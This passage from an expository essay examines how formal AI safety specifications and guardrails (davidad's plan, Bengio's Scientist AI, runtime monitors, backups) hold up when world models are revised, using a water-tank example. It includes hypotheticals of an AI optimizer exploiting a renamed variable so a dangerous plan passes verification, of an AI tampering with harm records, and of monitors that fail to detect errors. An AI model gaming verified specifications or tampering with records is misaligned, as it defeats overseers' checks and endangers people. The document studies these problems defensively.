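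The author of the original rule might not have known to do this. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could test whether their concepts are natural latents, to check that their work is likely to carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. T passes that test in the one-temperature model. Both halves of the tank always have the same temperature in that model, so T is redundant over them. But the old and new models disagree on observables, because the old one rules out a tank at 92 °C above and 60 °C below. The test relies on the old model's predictions, which were wrong.

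### When the predictions change

This is a serious limitation, since people usually revise a world model because it predicted something badly. But some revisions preserve the predictions. Engineers may switch to a representation that needs less computation, or physicists may find a deeper explanation for facts they already predicted correctly. De Blanc's agent moves from classical to quantum physics, and the two theories make nearly the same predictions about warm water in a tank. The theorem supports carrying temperature over to the new model in that case, but not near absolute zero, where the predictions differ.

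Wentworth and Lorell allow the old and new models to agree about some things and not others, since X and Y need not be everything the models predict. Even for X and Y, the proof needs only that f(X) and g(Y) still coincide under the new model, so the new model may change how likely each temperature is.

A concept that survives a change of model can still be ambiguous. In the two-layer model, the left and right sides of the upper layer show the same temperature, so the theorem applies to them and T translates into U. The two sides of the lower layer also agree, so T likewise translates into L. Each translation is correct for its own layer, but they contradict each other whenever the layers differ in temperature. A rule about T therefore has at least two translations, while a rule about "the temperature that both sides of the outlet share" has one.

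*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, shows that two models can make nearly equal predictions, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, without having nearly equal concepts. Its example is a channel that carries a million bits. One model assigns almost all its probability to the output being a copy of the input, and the other to the output being unrelated noise. Each gives the other possibility a probability of about one in a quadrillion, or 2⁻⁵⁰.

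The two models differ by only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits. In the first model the whole message is an approximate natural latent, while in the second an empty variable is, because the input and output have nothing in common to explain. Comparing about a hundred bits at the two ends of the channel would be enough to convince someone who thought the output was noise that the channel copies its input.

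A reader replied that this may be how learning should work, since one short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a whole system. That is a good defense of the learner, but it doesn't solve the problem for a specification written in the old terms. For example, engineers may write a specification about "the temperature of the tank" because they are almost certain that the tank is well mixed. Two differing thermometer readings can then show that it has no single temperature.

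The post also describes a partial repair, which constructs a particular latent by redrawing each part of the data at random, given the other parts. For the channel, the two models still disagree about how likely this latent's values are, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. The general bound is weak because it grows with the number of variables.

Another result gives modelers a check they can run beforehand. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, if a latent stays approximately natural however one shifts the weights between several candidate models, it is approximately natural in each of them. The post's example is a mixture of share-price models, with "market conditions" as the latent. If one of the models outputs random prices, the latent stops being natural as that model's weight rises. Engineers who had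 a two-layer tank among their candidates would discover the trouble with T in the same way. The check can't reveal problems with a model that isn't among the candidates.

### Boundaries between people and their surroundings

A specification might need only a few durable concepts if it covered only part of what people value. This idea underlies davidad's *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*, from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early plan that davidad has since marked as largely outdated. The hypothesis is that there is a set of human-understandable features of the possible histories in a world model, that humanity very probably survives if all of these features stay near zero, and that keeping them near zero is feasible.

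*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, uses a concert as an analogy. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. The limit can protect their hearing without capturing what makes a concert good.

The features that davidad has in mind are mostly violations of *boundaries*, the divisions between a person or other agent and its surroundings. The optimism rests largely on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant toward formalizing boundaries as a natural abstraction. Kolly and Segerie describe the violations in terms of *Markov blankets*, sets of variables that separate an inside from an outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the outside by observing the inside.

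That is the mediation condition again, but the redundancy condition generally fails, because someone who knows the state of a person's organs can't generally work out what is touching the skin. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the state of a boundary will translate between models. The boundary's existence is a better candidate for translation. They argue that when one component of a system stays almost constant while everything else gets scrambled, that component should be approximately natural between an early state and a late one. Similarly, the molecules in a body move about constantly, but the body is still there an hour later and can be identified from its state at either time. This analogy suggests that a boundary's existence might translate, but it is far from a proof.

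Boundaries have a clear advantage over the 80 °C rule when someone discovers a new danger. When chemists found that an impurity could burst the tank at 70 °C, the old rule kept its meaning, and a verifier running on the corrected model still reported success. Suppose the rule had instead been that nothing from the tank may injure a person through the skin. Whoever wrote that rule would not have needed to think of impurities. Once the corrected model included the rupture and the people nearby, the verifier would have failed to find a proof, which would have warned the engineers. The decibel limit is more like the 80 °C rule, because a drug can damage hearing even in a silent room.

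A boundary is, however, a crude stand-in for welfare. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's own example that the approach could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Treating the cancer would mean crossing the boundary. Surgery and assault both break the skin, and telling them apart takes a concept such as consent, which is much harder to find in a physical model. Kolly and Segerie also note that davidad wanted such specifications to keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They think relying on the specifications for decades could be risky.

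The plan includes a version-control system for preferences because davidad expected that, even with boundaries, they would need to be "rebased" whenever the underlying causal model changed.

### Concepts that a neural network ties to the world

Some concepts are hard to define in any vocabulary. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications with *learned bindings*. The top level is an ordinary logical formula, such as "no person is ever in danger of scalding". A neural network trained on examples determines which states of the world model count as danger of scalding. The verifier treats the network as a predicate, a test that is true of some states and false of others.

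Such a formula can break when the model is revised, even though it doesn't mention temperatures, because the network depends on them. If the network learned from the one-temperature model, it takes a single number as input, but the two-layer model supplies a pair, so someone has to specify how the concept applies to the new states.

One way is to put a translation map in front of the old network. Someone then has to choose between the mean and the maximum again, and reviewers are less likely to notice that choice inside the map. The other way is to train a new network on examples of layered tanks. People then only have to judge cases, and most would say without hesitation that 92 °C at the tap is dangerous, even if they couldn't write down a general rule.

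With retraining, the old examples are all uniform tanks, so we can't tell from them whether a network has learned to judge the mean or the maximum. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a system learns a reward function from human data, because most sources of data leave several functions possible even with infinite data, and people typically can't interpret the learned function. A verifier can prove that a system satisfies the new predicate, but not that the predicate still means what the old one did.

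Bindings can break even when nobody has learned anything new about the world. If the world model is a trained network, retraining it may give the same physical state different internal coordinates. The more similar the internals of two good models are, the easier such a break is to repair.

### Do different AI models learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as evidence of convergence. The paper proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text (the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. The evidence in other work from 2026 is more mixed.

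In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that commonly used scores for the similarity between networks rise with network size, even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Wide networks get higher scores by chance. Deep networks have more layers to compare, which raises the best match, and researchers often report only that match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one network's data so that its items no longer corresponded to the other's, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

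After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbors, such as which pictures were most like a given picture, but not in how far apart those neighbors were. Chance could hardly explain the match, because with 1,001 items and ten neighbors each, unrelated networks would share only about 1 percent of their neighbors.

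You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the important distinction, at any scale, is between relations and distances. They connected all the items in each network's representation using the set of links with the shortest total length, then compared which links the networks shared. Agreement on these links generally grew with the networks' capacity, so convergence isn't limited to close neighbors. When they also required the links' lengths to match, agreement weakened, and stricter matching made it grow less with capacity.

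Agreement about relations should help an engineer find the part of a new model that deals with hot water. But it isn't enough to carry over a safety specification such as a limit of 80 °C, because two models can agree on which states resemble each other while spacing temperatures differently. Someone would have to set the limit again using measured examples, ideally from close to the limit, where tests are most dangerous.

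In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, the study closest to a revised world model, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what happens in five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and pushing an object. The models used different pretrained vision systems but the same predictor design. With training, the predictors built on the vision systems SigLIP and MAE came to share more neighbors with a reference model built on a third, DINOv2. A predictor built on ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed far from the reference throughout. Convergence didn't increase steadily with longer training.

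Li and colleagues then tested whether the similarity was useful. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters between them. This is close to what an engineer would do to reconnect a learned binding. In the maze, the combined models succeeded in 72 to 90 percent of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, the two combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 62 and 64 percent, although each model alone had succeeded in more than 80 percent. When the first layers came from MAE, success fell to 2 percent and zero. Li and colleagues attributed this mainly to MAE's weaker planning in that task, since an adapter can't supply information that the first model never extracted.

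Language models show a similar limit. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were similar mainly while processing the input, before they reached a decision. They were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. That comparison deserves some caution, because Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates this measure. It still shows that networks can score high because they share a design, without any learning.

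Even a perfect score would leave open what the representations mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar activation patterns don't determine what a representation is about, because the same pattern may fit several contents. For example, two networks trained on well-mixed tanks could develop identical internal variables that track temperature. Their agreement would be no evidence about whether the variable stands for the mean or the maximum temperature, because the two were equal in every training tank.

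## Can a system prepare for revision by holding many models at once?

Designers who can't be sure that a concept will survive every later model can try to prepare for several later models at once. If a guarantee already covers the corrected model, it needs no repair when the correction is made. But someone has to describe the possible corrections before anyone has discovered them.

### A guarantee that holds in every model of a set

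Suppose three engineers study how often the tank's heater switch sticks, and their models put the risk of overheating within a year at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. If nobody knows which model is right, a verifier can treat them as a credal set, take the highest figure and guarantee a risk of at most 0.04. No mixture of the three models gives a risk above 0.04, so adding every mixture to the set doesn't change the guarantee.

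If a later study finds a risk of 0.09, the guarantee was false, and the calculation could not have revealed this. The engineers could have added a model with a risk of 0.09 as a precaution, but if the permitted risk is 0.05, the verifier would then have rejected the controller even if the true risk was 0.01. Widening the set to include every possible world leads to level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where nobody can prove the tank's limit.

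davidad planned to use *infra-Bayesian* world models, and mostly means credal sets by this. The name comes from a version of the theory by Kosoy and Appel, one of several groups that arrived at the idea separately. Its attraction is that one model can combine two kinds of uncertainty. The tank's model can contain a probability that the switch sticks alongside a whole range of possibilities for the household's use of hot water.

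Because such a model returns a set of distributions at every step, the worst case may use a different distribution each time. Suppose one engineer thinks the switch sticks with probability 0.1 in summer and never in winter, and another thinks the reverse. Both put the yearly risk at 0.1. A verifier that takes the worst case separately for each season gets 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This is higher than either engineer's estimate, but it also covers a later model that neither engineer proposed, in which the switch sticks with probability 0.1 in both seasons.

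In the discussion under davidad's post, a commenter restated the plan as proving that a policy works with high probability in all the models at once, where the set "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". The set has to be wide enough that any harmful side effect of a dangerous AI's plan shows up in at least one model, but narrow enough that some useful policy passes. The commenter thought much of the work would be in striking this balance and wanted to see a minimal example, which davidad reportedly agreed should be possible. The request is reasonable, since even the tank's designers have to choose between a set that may miss the truth and one that rules out a safe controller.

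A credal set handles parameter changes that stay inside it. It can also handle a refinement if someone has chosen how the new states map to the old ones and every new state stays within the old ranges. It doesn't help anyone choose that mapping. It also doesn't help with a missing cause or a replacement, because all the models in the set describe the tank by its temperature.

### Weighing theories by the evidence

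A far-fetched model counts as much in a credal set as a well-supported one. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024) instead starts with an AI that weighs theories by the evidence. Like AIXI, it can treat computer programs of any length as theories and favor the short ones, for example by giving a program of L bits a starting weight proportional to 2^(−L). It then raises the weight of theories that explain the data well and lowers the weight of the rest, which produces a set of weights called the *posterior*. Bengio's safety rule is to reject an action if any plausible theory predicts it will cause major harm.

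Suppose the action is to heat the tank to 75 °C, and harm means an injury to someone in the house. The AI considers three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water mixes well | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The water forms layers | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| An impurity has weakened the tank | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.0332. The worst case is 0.6. If the permitted risk is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the heating, and one that uses the worst case forbids it.

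In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the choice by imagining a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. A vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. But the most worried member's estimate of the risk can't be lower than the correct one. Since some members are more credible than others, Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

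One way is to pick the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and use that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. In the table, this is the impurity theory, so the estimate is 0.6. The paper proves that with enough data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true theory is among the candidates. It doesn't establish how much data is enough.

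Another method doesn't require the observations to be independent. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. For the three theories in the table, the fractions are 1, 0.26 and 0.05. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps all three and estimates the risk at 0.6. With α = 0.1, it drops the impurity theory, and the estimate falls to 0.01. To be 99 percent sure that the true theory never drops out, designers need an α below 0.01 times that theory's starting weight. If the impurity theory is true and started at 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

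Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward of each arm, which made 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so explosions were few and rewards were low. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a risk of 0.1 per step, since that risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

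The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, and "explosion" meant the same thing in all of them. The experiment therefore provides evidence about parameter changes, but not about cases where the right theory is missing or describes the machine in different terms.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

The harm bounds in the 2024 paper hold only if the true theory has some weight at the start. Bengio calls missing theories the "really serious danger", because the AI could then be confidently wrong about harm. Extra false theories are less of a worry, since they only make the AI too cautious. To reduce the danger, the AI would read the scientific literature and include every theory people have proposed. It could then miss only theories "that humans also miss".

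This would help if a chemist had already published the finding about the impurity and the tank's engineers hadn't read it. If nobody had discovered it yet, the AI would have to do so itself. In principle it could, because its theories include programs of any length. But a theory that takes 100 bits more to write down than its rivals starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of their weight. To keep such a theory in the cautious set before the evidence for it arrives, α would have to be even smaller. The set would then also contain a vast number of absurd theories, some of which predict disaster from harmless actions.

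Bengio and his co-authors list this excessive caution as an open problem. They also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, such as a short story about what might go wrong. That would be closer to how engineers think about risks, and no single theory would have to describe everything correctly.

### Who defines harm inside a theory?

In the simplest version of the 2024 paper's setting, a fixed rule determines how likely each state is to be harmful, and a theory τ only predicts which state comes next. Leaving out rewards, the probability that action a in state s causes harm is

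P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) · P(harm | s′), summed over all next states s′.

This works only if all theories use the same states, and the theories in the table don't. A more general approach is to give each theory its own probability of harm. Each theory then includes both a physical account and an interpretation of "harm", and something has to supply that interpretation even for a theory that nobody has invented yet.

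Bengio wants the AI to infer all the plausible interpretations of harm from human culture, perhaps after a democratic process has described in ordinary language which harms matter. He doesn't want people to label examples of harm, because an AI could too easily overfit them.

Ordinary language has an advantage here because people have written a great deal about scalds, in medical reports, plumbing manuals and everyday conversation. A theory with layers has to fit those texts too, so it has to connect scalds with the water that reaches the tap, and nobody needs to choose between the mean and the maximum temperature. A theory with the impurity would likewise have to connect ruptured tanks with injuries. An AI that considers these theories can therefore cope with a refinement or a missing cause, which the 80 °C rule could not. Human culture would help much less in interpreting the rule itself,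 because few texts outside the old specification bear on which temperature its author meant.

Data can't always distinguish between two interpretations. The 2024 paper compares a theory in which H = 1 means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays the same. A small enough α keeps both theories in the cautious set. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the AI could then avoid tampering even the first time. For the same reason, a cautious guardrail that had data only from well-mixed tanks would consider both that a temperature limit might apply to the mean and that it might apply to the maximum, and would enforce the stricter interpretation.

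### Sentences as a fixed vocabulary

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the program, which Bengio pursues at the research organization LawZero. Its Scientist AI describes the world with an enormous number of yes-or-no variables, each named by a statement in natural language, mathematics or code, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A theory is a causal model that determines the values of these variables. The physics can change from theory to theory while the statements stay the same, so this approach could help even with a replacement. Designers pick the harmful event from the same language.

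A trained network estimates the probabilities. It can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, as in the table, and the two answers should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which examines this requirement in language models, notes that earlier research found that the models' probabilities broke even simpler rules, such as the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

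The guardrail compares acting with not acting and blocks an action that raises the odds of harm too much. If heating the tank has a 0.0332 chance of harm and leaving it off has a 0.001 chance, heating multiplies the odds by about 34. A strict enough guardrail would block heating, even though it uses only the average chance of harm.

The network is also supposed to have *semantic coverage*, meaning it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data do. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty about harm and make the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues assume semantic coverage rather than prove it. They accept that a network can be fluent without its variables referring to what the designers mean, but argue that a variable with the wrong meaning would be hard to reconcile with all the paraphrases, translations and measurements in the data.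 They suggest testing this with pairs of nearly identical statements.

A fixed list of statements also has a weakness, because each statement must describe a property that the world definitely has or lacks. "The tank's temperature is above 80 °C" seemed to meet this requirement until someone discovered the layers. Adding context can repair an unclear statement, but an engineer who has never heard of layers wouldn't think to add "at the top". "Someone is scalded" is safer because it depends less on any theory of tanks. According to the paper, the framework will probably need a better treatment of abstraction eventually.

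In the LessWrong discussion *Bengio's alignment proposal towards a cautious scientist AI*, one participant objected to the original proposal because an AI's concepts may not match the human ones they appear to match. Another thought the proposal still had to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The 2026 paper replies that the AI must express its explanations in sentences, which people can inspect and which must support its predictions. The paper concedes that this is only a partial answer, since the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

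The paper's safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, where danger is defined by the posterior rather than the truth. If the data contain no evidence of the impurity, a predictor that rates heating the tank to 75 °C as safe doesn't count as dangerous. When later evidence is added to the dataset for another training run, the same predictor may count as dangerous. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that any proof of safety depends on a world model, and a posterior over many theories is still a world model.

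### An allowance for a wrong model

A simpler precaution is to weaken the guarantee to allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, use a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.990 if ε is 0.00001, but only 0.368 if ε is 0.001.

The formula multiplies the chances of getting through each step without an error, so ε has to be the chance of an error given that none occurred in earlier steps. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error in each step, the safe bound is 1 − nε. This bound is still 0.990 in the first case, but zero in the second.

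It also takes a long time to show that ε is small. If errors are independent, it takes about 300,000 minutes (208 days) without an error to be 95 percent confident that ε is at most 0.00001. Even then, the bound applies only to conditions like those during the test. For example, layers might never form in a house where people use hot water all day, but then form the first time they go away on holiday.

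An error here is a wrong prediction. If T is the mean temperature and the model predicts it correctly every minute, then ε is zero and the formula gives a guarantee of 1, even while the upper layer is at 92 °C. The allowance covers parameter changes and any other surprise that makes the predicted values of the old variables wrong. It assumes that the specification still expresses what its authors wanted.

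One could add a second allowance, η, for the chance that it doesn't. This would apply once rather than at every step, because a rule that no longer serves its purpose will fail to serve it for the whole run. If η is 0.1 and this failure is independent of any prediction errors, the guarantee falls from 0.990 to 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891. Engineers can estimate ε by comparing predictions with measurements, but no similar measurement exists for η.

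### Staying where the physics is known

Some parts of science are much less likely to change than others. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished but see good reason to believe its best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to present AI systems. Their most ambitious proposal uses a world model that is a sound abstraction of known physics and adds a clause to the specification requiring the system to stay in the domain where that physics is known to hold. If D is that domain, the tank's rule becomes "T ≤ 80, and the tank stays in D".

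The proof uses induction, so it isn't circular, even though it relies on the physics to show that the system stays where the physics is reliable. If the tank starts in D, the physics is accurate for the first step. The proof shows that this step ends in D, so the physics is accurate for the second step too, and so on. The argument fails only if the tank didn't start in D or if something outside the model pushes it out, and monitoring has to detect these cases while the system runs.

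The clause is a good defense against replacement. A successor to today's physics would have to reproduce its correct predictions inside D, just as relativity reproduces Newton's at low speeds, so engineers could keep using the old model and rule there. For example, D might include only conditions close enough to equilibrium for a 3-degree margin to cover every competing definition of temperature. But some useful systems can't satisfy the clause, such as an AI that runs experiments at the edge of known physics.

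Grounding the model in physics could also let engineers make some discoveries earlier. Known physics implies that warm water rises, so engineers who tried to prove that the one-temperature model is a sound abstraction would discover the layers before installing the tank. They would still have to decide whether "too hot" refers to the mean or the maximum temperature. The impurity is harder to anticipate, because the laws of physics don't determine what is in a town's water. Engineers would have to measure the water or allow for every possible composition.

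Dalrymple and colleagues expect such models to require immense computation and propose to assemble them from smaller modules. Because nobody can derive a household's behavior from its atoms, they would combine strong models of the machinery with weaker models of the people around it. A specification about injuries would depend on both kinds of model.

### Translating the goal before switching the agent on

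The remaining strategy is to translate the goal in advance, as de Blanc proposed. De Blanc expected that in practice an agent would consider many ontologies. A programmer could describe these compactly as a *parametric family*, a collection of models that differ in a few numbers. For the corridor, the family might contain every length from 2 to 100 squares.

People could then inspect the translations before turning the agent on. Someone who had written "never stand on the second square" for a corridor with four squares would see how the rule was translated for corridors with five, six or seven, and might realize that it could mean two different things.

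For the tank, the family could contain models with any number k of equal layers, and the author could require that no layer exceed 80 °C. The heater can warm the whole tank by 2 degrees in a minute, so in the worst case it warms a single layer by 2k degrees in that time. If the controller reads the hottest layer and heats whenever that layer is at 75 °C or lower, the water gets no hotter than 79 °C with two layers but can reach 81 °C with three. The engineers would learn before installation that they should lower the cut-off to 74 °C. Preparing for ten layers would mean a cut-off of 60 °C, and with enough layers the cut-off would be too low for the household to have hot water.

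A family of models like this handles the parameter changes and refinements that its author foresaw. It covers a missing cause or a replacement theory only if someone has already included it. For example, a family that models straight corridors of any length doesn't include a corridor that forks.

De Blanc's other suggestion, a single all-inclusive model, would turn later discoveries into parameter changes. The number of states need not be an obstacle. A model that divides the tank into 1,000 cells, each with 100 possible temperatures, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ states, but the single rule "no cell is above 80 °C" applies to all of them.

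*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is a more radical choice of vocabulary, which expresses everything desirable as computations that are valuable in themselves, rather than as arrangements of physical objects. davidad finds something in this direction philosophically promising for the long run, but expects policies based on it to violate conservative safety requirements.

Even a very large state space doesn't supply the missing part of a specification. The engineers could include a variable for each known chemical's concentration in the water. The model could then represent the impurity from the beginning, but the rule would still allow 75 °C until someone learned that the impurity makes tanks burst.

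## What should happen when the model is revised while the system is in use?

Engineers will have to make some corrections after the controller has started heating water, however many models they prepare. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system as it runs, switching to a backup if the world model looks wrong, and verifying the system for only a limited time. They say less about how people should then correct the model, rewrite the safety rule, prove it again and approve the result. Ideas for those steps come mainly from davidad's 2022 plan and from Safeguarded AI, the British program that replaced it.

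### The first warning

Suppose the thermometer and the heating element are both in the upper half of the storage tank. The world model still has a single temperature T, which rises at most 2 degrees in a minute with the heater on. While nobody is drawing water, the reading goes from 70 °C to 74 °C in a minute. A *runtime monitor*, a program that compares the model's predictions with the readings as they arrive, raises an alarm because the model allows at most 72 °C.

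This alarm comes in time. The controller stops heating above 75 °C, so even a 4-degree rise takes the reading no higher than 79 °C. But nobody knows yet whether 4 degrees is the worst case, and the old proof assumed a worst case of 2.

Other alarms come too late. If the plumber's 6-degree heater starts with a cold tank, the first reading that contradicts the model is about 20 °C, which leaves plenty of time to react. If the water is already at 75 °C, the first such reading is 81 °C. A monitor therefore prevents harm only if the model's errors show up before they matter, or if the rule leaves a margin for one bad step.

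An alarm also doesn't show why the prediction failed. The heater may be stronger than labeled, the thermometer may be faulty, or the water may have formed layers. The engineers could stop the alarms by changing the constant from 2 to 4. The proof would succeed again, because it works for any rise of up to 5 degrees. But if the water has formed layers, this would treat a refinement as a parameter change. The tank would be safe as long as the thermometer stayed at the top. If a technician later moved it to the bottom, the reading would hardly rise while the water above it came to a boil, and the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm because the model sets no minimum for the rise.

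In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. When visibility falls below what engineers assumed, the car has to both detect the change and work out what it means for safe driving.

### Failures that a monitor can't detect

What a monitor can detect depends on what it measures and on what the model predicts:

| What is wrong | What the monitored reading does | Alarm? |
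|---|---|---|
| The heater adds 6 degrees in a minute | Rises by 6 | Yes |
| The water forms layers, and the monitor uses a thermometer at the top | Rises by 4 | Yes |
| The water forms layers, and the monitor uses the average of two thermometers | Rises by 2 | No, even with the upper layer at 92 °C |
| An impurity lets the tank burst at 70 °C | Behaves normally | No |

Two thermometers provide evidence of layers, but averaging their readings discards it. The one-temperature model predicts that both thermometers agree, so a monitor that compared the separate readings would raise an alarm. Engineers can catch more errors by checking everything they measure, not only the quantity in the safety rule.

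Using the thermometers better would not help with the impurity, because the model predicts T correctly and makes no prediction about bursting. The engineers will learn of the danger when a chemist tells them or a tank bursts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. A model that predicts rewards can represent two situations identically even when they differ in a way that affects which action is safe. They also warn that a system that uses the same internal representation to predict outcomes and score them can get both the prediction and the score wrong at once. A monitor that takes its variables from the world model has the same weakness.

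Cautious models make errors harder to detect. The tank's model allows the temperature to fall by any amount, so no fall can trigger an alarm, even if hot water is pouring out through a crack. Probabilities are also hard to check. Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of overheating at no more than 0.05 and the true risk is 0.08. A single tank has about an even chance of running for eight years without overheating. In a fleet of 1,000 tanks, about 80 would overheat in the first year, compared with the 50 or so that the model allows. Chance would hardly explain that difference. Checking a model's probabilities against observed failures therefore suits products that exist in large numbers better than a single powerful AI system.

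Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, lists run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defense. That role seems right, since a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the specification still serves its purpose.

### The backup and the time limit

After an alarm, the simplest response is to disable the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this isn't always safe, for example when the system is controlling a moving car. They therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their example, a self-driving car has a full set of rules for the situations its designers modeled and a smaller core of rules for everything else. The backup has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

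For the tank, the backup can be to switch the heater off. The proof that this is safe assumes only that the hottest water gets no hotter while the heater is off. That is still true in a tank with layers, because mixing can't heat the hottest water. The backup's guarantee therefore survives the discovery that invalidated the main controller's proof. Simple backups generally have this advantage because their proofs rely on fewer assumptions that a discovery could overturn.

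A backup can still rest on the mistake that caused the trouble. If news of the impurity triggers the alarm when the tank is at 78 °C, switching the heater off leaves the tank hot enough to burst. The heater also cannot stay off for long, because *Legionella* bacteria grow in lukewarm water, and the rule about T does not cover them. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how to judge whether a backup is trustworthy when nobody yet knows what is wrong with the main model.

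They also propose approving a system for a fixed period. If it doesn't pass verification again by the end, it shuts down or goes into a safe mode. A shorter period makes verification easier because the proof has to cover fewer steps. In davidad's plan, as Kolly and Segerie describe it, the top-level policy might run for a week and the narrow agents under it for a minute. Training would give them negative reward for continuing past the limit.

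The time limit also makes the guarantee look better than it is. If the chance of a model error is one in a million per minute, the guarantee that came to 0.59 for a year is 0.99 for one week. But over 52 consecutive one-week approvals, it falls back to 0.59. Renewal helps only if someone uses it to look for errors, because running the same proof on the same model will give the same answer.

### Rewriting the rule

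Suppose the engineers trace the alarm to the layers and adopt a model with an upper temperature U and a lower temperature L. The rule still limits T to 80 °C.

davidad anticipated this step in 2022. The plan included two version-control systems. One would track edits to the causal model, along with who had reviewed each part and where people had agreed to disagree. The other would do the same for models of people's preferences, which "will need to be “rebased” when the causal model they are relative to changes". In their 2023 explanation, Kolly and Segerie compare this to an operation in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, and say that existing moral requirements may need updating when the world model gains new concepts.

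Suppose a programmer adds a safety check to version 1 of a program while a colleague turns version 1 into version 2. Git can rebase the programmer's changes, which means applying them again on top of version 2 as if the work had started there. If both people changed the same lines, Git stops and reports a *conflict*, and a person has to decide what the lines should be. Otherwise, Git finishes without human input.

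A rebase without conflicts can still produce a broken program. Suppose the safety check switches the heater off when a function called "temperature" returns more than 80, and the colleague has changed that function to return degrees Fahrenheit. The two changes are on different lines, so Git reports no conflict. The program runs but switches the heater off at 80 °F, which is about 27 °C.

Both outcomes are possible with the tank. If the engineers delete T from the model, the old rule fails to *type-check*, meaning it contains a name that doesn't exist or has the wrong kind of value. The tool reports the problem, and someone has to decide whether the limit applies to the mean, the maximum or something else. De Blanc's program or a successor could suggest candidates.

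But suppose the modeler adds U and L but keeps the name T for the mean temperature, because the heating bill is calculated from it. The rule still type-checks, and the verifier can still prove it. At first nothing goes wrong, because the old controller reads the thermometer at the top. Later an AI system looking for cheaper ways to run the tank proposes heating the upper layer to 92 °C while the lower one stays at 60 °C. The mean is 76 °C, so the plan passes verification, and someone gets scalded.

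So a modeler's choice of name determined whether anyone had to think about the rule, and the modeler may never have seen the rule. One precaution is to retire a name whenever its meaning changes, so that every rule containing it produces a conflict. This works, but it also flags rules that the change doesn't affect. If 300 rules contain T and only four depend on which part of the water it describes, reviewers may well start approving the conflicts without reading them.

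Ammann's program aims for better tools than Git, which would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text. These tools would show which constraint a conflicting change violates, and could reject changes submitted without a proof. If the objects included units, such a tool could catch the Fahrenheit mistake, but not the change from "the temperature" to "the mean temperature", because both are temperatures in degrees Celsius and the rule has a valid proof in each model.

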